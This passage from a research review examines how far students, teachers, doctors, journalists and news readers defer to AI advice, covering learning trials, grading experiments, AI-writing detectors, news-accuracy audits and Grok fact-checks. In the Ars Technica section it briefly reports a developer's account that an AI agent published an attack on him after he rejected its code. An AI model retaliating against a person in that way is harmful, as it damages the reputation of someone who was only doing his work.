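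If so, a chatbot that was always right might have done just as much harm. Students would have scored even higher in practice and still not learned to solve the problems. This is a difficulty for the view that people should defer to whichever source is more accurate, because people who set their own reasoning aside don't get better at it. RAIR, which measures adoption of correct AI advice, has the same limitation because it counts copying a right answer as a success.

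The students didn't notice the problem. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not.

The trial covered one subject in one school. Students took the exam straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the loss lasts. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, quotes co-author Alp Sungu as saying they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering".

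Later research on ordinary chatbots has mostly found the same. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) cites two other studies in which students learned less because they asked for answers. Purpose-built AI tutors have had better results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which students who got a maths question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. After a hint, 65% solved the problem on their second attempt, compared with 91% after a chat with a human tutor. Students did about as well with LearnLM, an AI model designed for teaching, when human tutors supervised its messages. The reviewers found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages it drafted.

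However, a second attempt right after getting help is more like Bastani and colleagues' practice marks than their exam marks. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning by comparing test scores before and after tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones, even though the AI tutors planned the lessons themselves. So AI doesn't have to harm learning, but a chatbot that gives students answers on request probably will.

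### Whether students notice mistakes

Checking an answer is hardest for people still learning the subject. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study in which Tiffany Li and colleagues gave 177 college students and other adults a chatbot to help them learn introductory statistics. The researchers had programmed some factual errors into its answers. Participants could consult an online textbook and search engines, and earned a small bonus for reporting a problem.

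On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. So wrong answers cut learners' accuracy by more than half, about as much as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* describes the study as a quasi-experiment, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, though the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

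Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help beginners much because they know little about the subject. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot wrote. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when it always expressed uncertainty, which gives some support to Shaw and Nave's suggestion that confident wording discourages scrutiny. But the effects on learning were mixed. A warning attached to every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can make learners defer less without helping them judge when to defer. Shorter replies helped learners spot errors of logic but didn't lead them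 to consult other resources more.

Students may sense that something is wrong with AI feedback without being able to say what. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave learners feedback containing varying numbers of AI errors as they worked on maths problems. Learners found the feedback less useful as the errors increased, but the amount they learned did not follow the same pattern.

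Medical students have more knowledge to check a chatbot's answers against. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The students had not begun clinical training but had just heard a lecture on AI's limitations. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

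Students who got worse and students who improved both rated the AI as influential. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this because they measured how much the AI had influenced students, not whether students thought it had helped. Also, no group reconsidered the case without AI, so a few of the 26 might have abandoned a good answer anyway.

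### Whose feedback students use

When asked, students say they trust their teachers more. Open Forum's *How students use* (2025) describes a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities in late 2024, about half of whom had used AI for feedback on their work. More than four in five of these users found AI feedback helpful, and a similar share said the same of teachers' feedback. But nine in ten called their teachers' feedback trustworthy, and only six in ten said this of AI's, according to Glessmer (2025), in *How and why do students use GenAI feedback?*

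The reasons students gave for using AI had little to do with its authority. Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025), in *GenAI vs teachers*, report that students liked getting feedback at any hour and in a less negative tone, and felt that asking was less risky. A student who is embarrassed to show her lecturer a rough draft may show it to ChatGPT and still believe the lecturer if the two disagree.

Labels naming the source affect students' opinions of feedback much as they affect patients' opinions of medical advice. *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and Swamy, 2025) found that 472 students rated AI feedback lower once they learned it came from AI.

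It is less clear that the label changes what students do with the feedback. In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) showed 273 trainee teachers in Germany a badly written goal for a maths lesson, along with feedback from an expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT-4, without telling them which. The trainees identified AI feedback correctly 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. They rated it as fairer and more useful when they mistook it for a human's.

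The trainees then rewrote the goal, carrying out 52% of the suggestions from AI, 45% of those from experts and 42% of those from fellow students. After statistical adjustment, only the quality of the feedback predicted how many suggestions they used, and neither the real source nor the trainees' guess about it made a significant difference. But they had been told to implement the suggestions and not their own ideas, so the experiment shows how well they could use each kind of feedback and gives little evidence of whether they would have chosen to follow it. In an older experiment that left students more freedom, described in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), Lipnevich and Smith gave students detailed feedback on essays and attributed it to an instructor or a computer. The attribution had little effect on how well the students did.

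People may put in more effort when they believe a person has read their work. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, had Claude write feedback for 148 adults taking an online coding tutorial and told about a third of them that it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this or were unsure spent more time on the tutorial than people who knew the feedback came from AI and waited just as long for it. The difference was fairly large (0.61 standard deviations) but did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set in advance.

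However, 46% of the people who were told that the AI feedback came from a human did not believe this, and they wrote simpler programs than people who were told the truth. Disbelief was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the simpler programs. Still, teachers take a risk when they present AI feedback as their own.

Students seem to accept AI feedback if a teacher takes responsibility for it. In interviews for *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university students generally could not tell which feedback AI had helped write, but wanted a human involved. Some students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) were content with an AI grader for practice but wanted a person to check marks that counted. One student interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) accepted AI wording that reflected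 the teacher's reading of the work, but rejected feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading.

### Whether teachers correct AI marks

That arrangement protects students only if teachers catch the AI's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or to an AI system, then asked the teacher to give a mark.

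The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw a student with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, while others saw a student with one, so the fair mark was 2. Anyone could work this out by counting the ticks.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

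A teacher who accepted the suggested mark would have been wrong by three points. After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the average error by 0.3 points, or 22%, when the suggested mark was too harsh, but made no significant difference when it was too generous.

The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* therefore overstates the result. Most of the error also occurred when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and teachers were no more willing to accept a generous mark from AI than from a colleague. Similarly, Gaube and colleagues found that doctors followed bad advice about equally often whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a human. The experiment also cannot show how much of the error came from the suggestion, because every teacher saw one, and some may have wanted to give a weak student credit for effort. A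 trial registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* would help to measure the suggestion's effect, since it includes teachers who mark without an AI suggestion.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred only to the harsh AI because its severity made it look competent. Teachers who rated its ability more highly left larger errors in place. But they gave these ratings after marking, and the online magazine Silicon Canals points out that a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of the AI that gave it.

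These teachers were not enthusiastic about letting AI grade, and their average willingness was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. The AI label had a clear effect only among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and the other teachers could be due to chance. The survey also had lower stakes than real marking, since no student would receive the mark, and half of the teachers finished it in about seven minutes.

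The harm from teachers accepting harsh AI marks depends on how often AI marks too harshly, which varies by system and subject. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave physics essays an average of 66 out of 100 and AI gave them 52. The AI's average rose to only 54 when researchers gave it a marking scheme, but to 64 when they also gave it essays that people had marked. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that AI marked handwritten university exams 0.68 marks out of 20 higher than a human did. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a study of 50 bioscience essays in which ChatGPT was too generous to weak essays and too hard on strong ones. If teachers correct generous marks more readily than harsh ones, the best students would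 lose most.

Asking a second AI system to check the first may not help much, because both may make the same mistakes. The University of Cambridge described a study of 761 psychology essays in which different AI models' marks were much closer to one another than to those given by human markers.

### AI-writing detectors

A teacher who doubts a suggested mark can reread the exercise, but she can't check an AI-writing detector's estimate of how much of an essay an AI system wrote in the same way. Most detectors are themselves AI systems, which developers train on examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart by statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. The detector then classifies the passages of a new essay and reports the share that look AI-written. A score of 84% means that the detector flagged 84% of the text, not that the student is 84%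 likely to have cheated.

The chance that a flagged essay was written by a human also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a university runs 100,000 essays through a hypothetical detector that flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones.

| Essays written by AI | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 980 | 38% |
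| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 1% |

In the middle row, a lecturer who believed every flag would be right nine times out of ten, but the university would still wrongly accuse 900 students of using AI. If each essay carries an independent 1% risk of a false flag, a student who writes 24 essays without AI over a degree has a 21% chance of at least one. In practice, some students' style probably resembles AI writing more than others', so fewer students would be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

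It is hard to know which row is realistic. Turnitin, which makes a widely used detector, estimates that more than half of Australian university assignments now involve AI in some form (Shukur, 2026, *More than half of Australian university students use AI*). But that estimate includes permitted uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain a topic.

Turnitin warns that its detector can misidentify human writing and should not be the sole basis for acting against a student. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reports that internal documents from Australian Catholic University, seen by the broadcaster ABC, recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% related to AI. These were referrals, not proven false accusations, and the university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it dismissed about a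 quarter of all referrals after investigation, but did not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

The university also said it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that it regularly used the detector as its only evidence. One student paramedic, whose essay had a score of 84%, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

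Accused students had to prove that they had done the work. The paramedic student produced dozens of pages of evidence. Staff asked others for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since ended. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" in the meantime, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate job.

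Drafts and notes can outweigh a detector's score. Suppose that 90% of students who wrote their own essays could produce convincing drafts, compared with 10% of those who had used AI. In the middle row of the table, the flagged students with convincing drafts would then include 810 innocent students and 800 guilty ones, so a student in this group would be about as likely to be innocent as guilty. In the top row, 85% of the group would be innocent. But in the middle row, another 90 innocent students would be flagged and have no convincing drafts, and a university that put the burden of proof on students would probably find those 90 guilty.

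Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. According to Bergin, internal documents show that the university had known about problems for more than a year. The University of Melbourne kept its detector and requires staff to find other evidence before reporting a student. Students and tutors told Farrago, the university's student magazine, that staff often don't clearly distinguish a flag from evidence.

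The University of Sydney allows AI in some assessments but not others. Danny Liu, who helped design the system, told the ABC that the university wants to verify whether students are learning, not whether they are cheating. An exam taken without AI, like the one in Turkey, can test learning without anyone guessing whether a student wrote an essay.

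## Do journalists and news readers defer to AI?

People are rarely tested on the news, so a reader who believes a wrong AI answer about a war or a tariff may never find out. Most people still trust news organisations more than chatbots, and only about one in ten gets news from a chatbot in a given week. But people who use chatbots for news trust them much more than other people do, and users of the social network X have asked AI systems more than a million times to check other people's posts.

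### How many people ask, and whether they check

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on an annual survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets. In early 2026, 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news at least weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that use did not grow in the UK (4%) or the US (6%).

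The British regulator Ofcom found that about 20% of Britons use AI to access news, five times the Reuters Institute's figure for the UK, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). The two surveys may have counted different things, since someone who reads the AI summary at the top of a search page is getting news from AI but might not say that she uses a chatbot.

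Across all markets, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. As with health advice, people may use chatbots because they already trust them, or may come to trust them through use.

Most of what people ask chatbots for doesn't compete with journalism. The most common request is a follow-up question about a story (42% of users). But a third of users, only about 3% of the public, have asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is.

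A reader can check a chatbot's answer by opening the article it cites. Tobitt reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often do this. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026) puts the figure for ChatGPT users at one in four. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people in six countries say they consistently click through from the AI answers that search engines display, while 28% say they rarely or never do.

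These figures are probably too high, since, as mentioned earlier, fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a source. People may mostly remember the times they checked, or they may say they check because they know it is the respectable answer. Those who do click through from a chatbot are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news, so at least some users doubt a chatbot's answers.

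People who suspect that a claim is false most often say they would check it with a news source they trust. In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, 38% gave this answer. The share rises to 43% if it includes people who would look for news outlets through a search engine or social media. People under 35 named news outlets about as often as older people did but were much more likely to name chatbots as well, so they seem to treat chatbots as an extra source rather than a replacement.

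### Errors in chatbots' answers about the news

Whether readers should trust chatbots less depends on how often the answers are wrong. One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants 30 real audience questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and whether they separated opinion from fact.

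They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini pushed up the average a good deal. For the other three assistants together, the rate was about 34%.

The 45% includes answers with problems that wouldn't necessarily give a reader a false belief. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), and an answer can be true even if the page it links to doesn't support it. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. Bad sourcing still matters because the link is the reader's main way of checking an answer. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one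 of the station's satirical programmes as fact and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

The study's design may have made the assistants' sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use, because each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The raters also worked for organisations that want AI companies to change how they use news. Nobody rated the broadcasters' own reports in the same way, so the study doesn't show how much more accurate a reader's information would be if she went to a news site instead.

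The findings suggest that readers would avoid many errors by trusting AI assistants on settled facts and going elsewhere for developing stories. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, so they gave readers little help in telling settled facts from developing stories.

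These rates are a year and a half old, and they were already falling. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and on its own questions the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. When the study came out, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was arguing for stricter rules on AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes other tests in which chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, for instance by making a conspiracy theory sound respectable. Readers would find such failures harder to notice than a wrong number.

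Separate BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. This is hard to reconcile with Tobitt's report that only 6% of people in the UK trust chatbots' answers about news. Perhaps people see summarising as a clerical task but think answering questions about the news requires judgement. The BBC also found that 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors, so these mistakes can reduce trust in outlets that didn't make them.

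### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024; last revised February 2026) measured how far people change their judgments when a chatbot disagrees with them, which surveys don't show. Students at the University of Osaka each read 30 Japanese news texts. Ten were written by people, ten by GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model), and ten were begun by a person and finished by GPT-2. The students estimated what percentage of each text a person had written, saw another estimate, and could then revise their own. They earned more for more accurate estimates.

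The table shows how much weight students gave the advice and how accurate it was. Accuracy here is 100% minus the advice's average distance from the truth, so an adviser who said 60% when the truth was 80% would score 80%. An adviser who always said 50% would score about 60%.

| Sessions | Adviser | Weight of advice | Accuracy of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 0.59 | 72.1% |
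| 2023–24 | Fellow students | 0.33 | 71.9% |
| 2025 | Linguists | 0.55 | 69.2% |
| 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 0.51 | 72.2% |
| 2025 | Students from earlier sessions | 0.32 | 71.6% |

The students gave ChatGPT's advice almost twice as much weight as one another's, although it was barely more accurate. This is another case of algorithm appreciation, but it did them little harm. A weight of about 0.5 is usually right for an adviser as accurate as oneself, so the students' main mistake was giving one another's advice too little weight.

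The comparison with linguists is rarer, because most experiments of this kind include no human expert. In the 2025 sessions, students gave the linguists' advice slightly more weight than ChatGPT's, a statistically significant difference, even though the linguists' advice was the least accurate. Fu and Hanaki caution against comparing the linguists' accuracy with that of the other advisers, because they had not paid the linguists for good estimates. The students didn't know about this difference in pay and never learned how accurate any adviser was, so they could judge the advisers only by reputation.

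Students relied on ChatGPT less in 2025 than in the earlier sessions, and Fu and Hanaki suggest that people's beliefs about AI detection had changed. By then the students also used ChatGPT more often, and some may have seen it fail.

The task was to judge how much of each text a person had written, which doesn't show whether the text is true. ChatGPT had to say how "real" each text was, but its instructions, unlike the students', didn't explain that this meant the share a person had written.

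### Fact-checks that made readers worse

DeVerna and colleagues, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), showed people political headlines, some with a fact-check by a popular LLM of the time. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. But on average its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did.

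The model did harm by labeling some true headlines false, which led people to believe them less, and by giving uncertain answers about some false headlines, which led people to believe them more.

The first error shows why a high detection rate isn't enough. Suppose people believe 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. If a fact-checker's warnings lower both figures by ten percentage points, people become more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The second error is partly reasonable. If a tool flags nine in ten false headlines and a smaller share of true ones, a headline it doesn't flag is more likely to be true than it was before the check. Readers who reasoned this way would be right on average, but they would be wrong about the false headlines the tool missed.

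The human fact-checks differed from the model's in quality as well as source, so the experiment doesn't show that people use a human's verdict better than an equally accurate model's. The experiment also used a model that is now long out of date.

### Asking Grok

X users now ask for such verdicts in public. They can reply to a post they doubt and tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, which posts an answer underneath. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in the six months after X introduced it. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, reports about 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. That was 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots on X.

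Not all of these people were deferring. A later study, *Fact-check?* (2026), notes that some users tag the bot to mock the post's author. Others presumably want support in an argument and would ignore an answer that went against them.

*Fact-check?* also gives the most recent comparison with professionals, from a revised version of Renault and colleagues' paper. Three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in an earlier version, where Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly did better than the bot that users consulted on X.

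These figures all measure agreement with fact-checkers, not accuracy. If two fact-checkers disagree about a post, Grok can't agree with both, so even a very good fact-checker would score well below 100%. In the newer figures, Grok agrees with the professionals about as often as they agree with each other. But it could reach that rate while making mistakes that none of them would make, and an average wouldn't show this.

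Renault and colleagues also found that reading an LLM's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. This was a better result than DeVerna and colleagues got. But when people knew which bot had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity. People who ask Grok are also much more likely to be Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. If people choose their fact-checker by its politics, they will defer most to the one whose verdicts are least likely to be unwelcome.

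Often the alternative to Grok is no check at all. Volunteers on X can write short corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post if enough other volunteers rate them helpful. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about and found that only 4.9% had received at least one proposed note. *Fact-check?* points out that X also has a rule against displaying notes that confirm a post, so someone who wants to know whether a surprising post is true can get a "yes" from Grok but not from Community Notes.

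Grok is least reliable when people most want an answer. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that was viewed more than 6.8 million times on X. Some of Grok's replies about the video confirmed the damage, while others denied it. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting the claims it was investigating to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before it published its own findings. Some of the models placed footage in Iran or Israel that came from neither, and accepted a fake council poster as official.

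Full Fact chose claims doubtful enough to need a professional, so its test is weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general. It also questioned the chatbots before its own article was available to them. A chatbot that searches the web may do much better a day later, after a journalist has checked the claim and published the result. If so, people who believe the chatbot are unknowingly relying on the journalist, and the chatbot is least reliable in the hours before anyone has reported the answer. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* similarly advises strongly against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story or war image, but says that its assessments may be more right than wrong across many posts.

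Researchers have also tried leaving the final decision to people. Human Progress' *LLMs show promising capabilities for fact checking on social media* summarises a three-month trial in which an LLM researched disputed posts and wrote notes for Community Notes, where volunteers rate its notes the same way they rate anyone else's.

### Reporters

Journalists use AI mostly for routine tasks. In a Reuters Institute survey of about 1,000 UK journalists in late 2024, 56% used it at work at least weekly, most often to transcribe interviews, translate or correct copy. About a fifth used it at least monthly to research stories. A reporter can check a transcript against the recording, but checking research may take as long as doing it. The survey did not measure how often journalists checked AI output, and researchers have not tested whether journalists catch errors planted in it, as they have with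 doctors. Much of the evidence comes from failures that became public.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, with novels they had never written. A freelance writer had produced it with AI for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and he admitted that he hadn't checked the results. King Features did not catch the mistake, and the *Sun-Times* newsroom did not review the supplement containing the list because it came from an outside supplier. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the supplement.

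The writer deferred to the AI, while the two newspapers relied on King Features, as newspapers had long done for bought-in puzzles and features. Readers noticed the errors when they looked for the books. The *Sun-Times* apologised and removed the supplement from its digital edition, but could not recall the printed copies. King Features dropped the writer.

The second failure happened at Ars Technica, a technology site whose staff knew AI's weaknesses well. In February 2026, it reported on Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who said an AI agent had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article included quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. The reporter, who was ill at the time, later explained that he had used AI tools while collecting quotations from Shambaugh's blog, ended up with a paraphrase, and not checked it against the original. Shambaugh himself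 noticed the invented quotations and said so publicly. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its editor published an apology.

This closely fits the definition of automation bias, because the evidence against the AI's output was on a public web page that the reporter already had. One search for each quotation would have exposed the error, just as one search for each title would have exposed the errors in the reading list. In both cases, outsiders did the quick checks that the people responsible had not done.

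Those outsiders were unusually well placed to catch the mistakes. Shambaugh knew what he had said, and anyone who tried to buy one of the books would have found that it wasn't for sale. If an AI summary of a long government report had instead omitted an important qualification, the people quoted might not have objected, and readers would have had nothing to look up. Known cases are therefore better evidence of which errors are easy to catch than of how often journalists follow AI when it is wrong.

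## What makes deference follow accuracy

A remedy for misplaced deference should be judged on both how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) and how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong (relative self-reliance, or RSR). A doctor who ignored AI would score perfectly on the second measure, but she would miss every correction it could have given her.

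In the invented example of 200 rashes, the doctor switched to the AI's answer in 26 of the 40 cases where only the AI was right and 8 of the 20 where only she was right. If a warning halved both numbers, her RSR would rise from 60% to 80%, and the warning would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But her RAIR would fall from 65% to 32.5%, and she would get 149 cases right instead of 158.

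### Citations

Many AI systems now cite sources so that users can check their answers. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues tested how physicians use such citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions. They first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, and could then change their own. The LLM's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

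Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, and only one physician did worse with it than without it. When physicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on what physicians thought of the AI's citations.

| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted the AI's right answer (RAIR) | Kept their own right answer (RSR) |
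|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to accept the AI's answer when a citation seemed to support it, whether or not the answer was correct. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to establish an answer that is wrong.

Still, physicians had reason to take citations into account. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. Physicians also made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They missed 61 corrections from the AI, including 33 when no citation seemed to support its answer, and abandoned 17 right answers for the AI's wrong ones. The study's counts imply that copying the AI every time would have made them right in 644 decisions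 instead of 608.

The figures for resisting wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. The researchers also didn't randomize whether citations seemed supportive. A physician who was unsure of her own answer may have been more likely both to see the citations as supporting the AI's answer and to switch to it. One who knew the AI was wrong may have read its citations more sceptically. Either tendency could produce the pattern in the table even if the citations changed nobody's mind.

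No group saw the AI's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether citations helped overall. Some physicians may also have changed their answers just because they had a second chance. In six cases, they dropped a right answer even though the AI had agreed with it. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment in which both right and wrong answers would appear with a passage that supports the answer, a passage that contradicts it, a passage that only matches its topic, or no passage.

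Earlier research on citations is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. But Chanda and colleagues cite another in which citations increased people's stated trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers chose the citations at random.

### Expressed uncertainty

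An AI system could instead show users how likely it is to be right. The probabilities that LLMs assign to possible answers contain some information about which answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how much of this information reaches users. Across their experiments, 301 people read answers that three older models gave to exam and trivia questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

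In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time. Estimates from participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer only about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

The researchers then had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever their actual probabilities. Participants were more confident when the wording was more confident. Longer explanations also made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

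Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by selecting the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. Participants in these trials were better at judging which answers were right, but they were no more accurate when they had to answer the exam questions themselves. Most knew too little to improve on the model. Across the exam experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

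Honest statements of uncertainty are therefore most useful to people who can act on them. A patient who reads that a chatbot is unsure about her rash can call her doctor, but the participants had nobody to ask.

### Warnings and withheld answers

Steyvers and colleagues' participants did not record an answer before seeing the model's, so the experiments could not measure RAIR or RSR. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three simple remedies and measured close equivalents of RAIR and RSR for each. The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many beans were in each of two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

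One group of participants saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with highlighting on the words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

On the logic questions, the highlighting and leaving the answer unstated helped people resist wrong advice. They also seemed to make people use less of the right advice, though that could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. On the bean estimates, none of the remedies significantly improved it. Leaving out the final number made people resist more bad advice, but by one measure it also made them ignore more good advice.

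None of the three made final answers significantly more accurate than ordinary advice. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

Surprisingly, the reminder worked best, even though it was the same on every answer and so gave no clue about which ones were wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to rethink the question. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that people might learn to ignore it, which is likely if they see it under every answer for months.

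### Explanations

An explanation should help if it makes an answer easier to check than to work out. If an AI system says a rash is fungal and points to a scaly ring at its edge, the doctor can look for the ring. If it says instead that fungal infections are common in warm weather, that doesn't help her tell this rash from an allergy.

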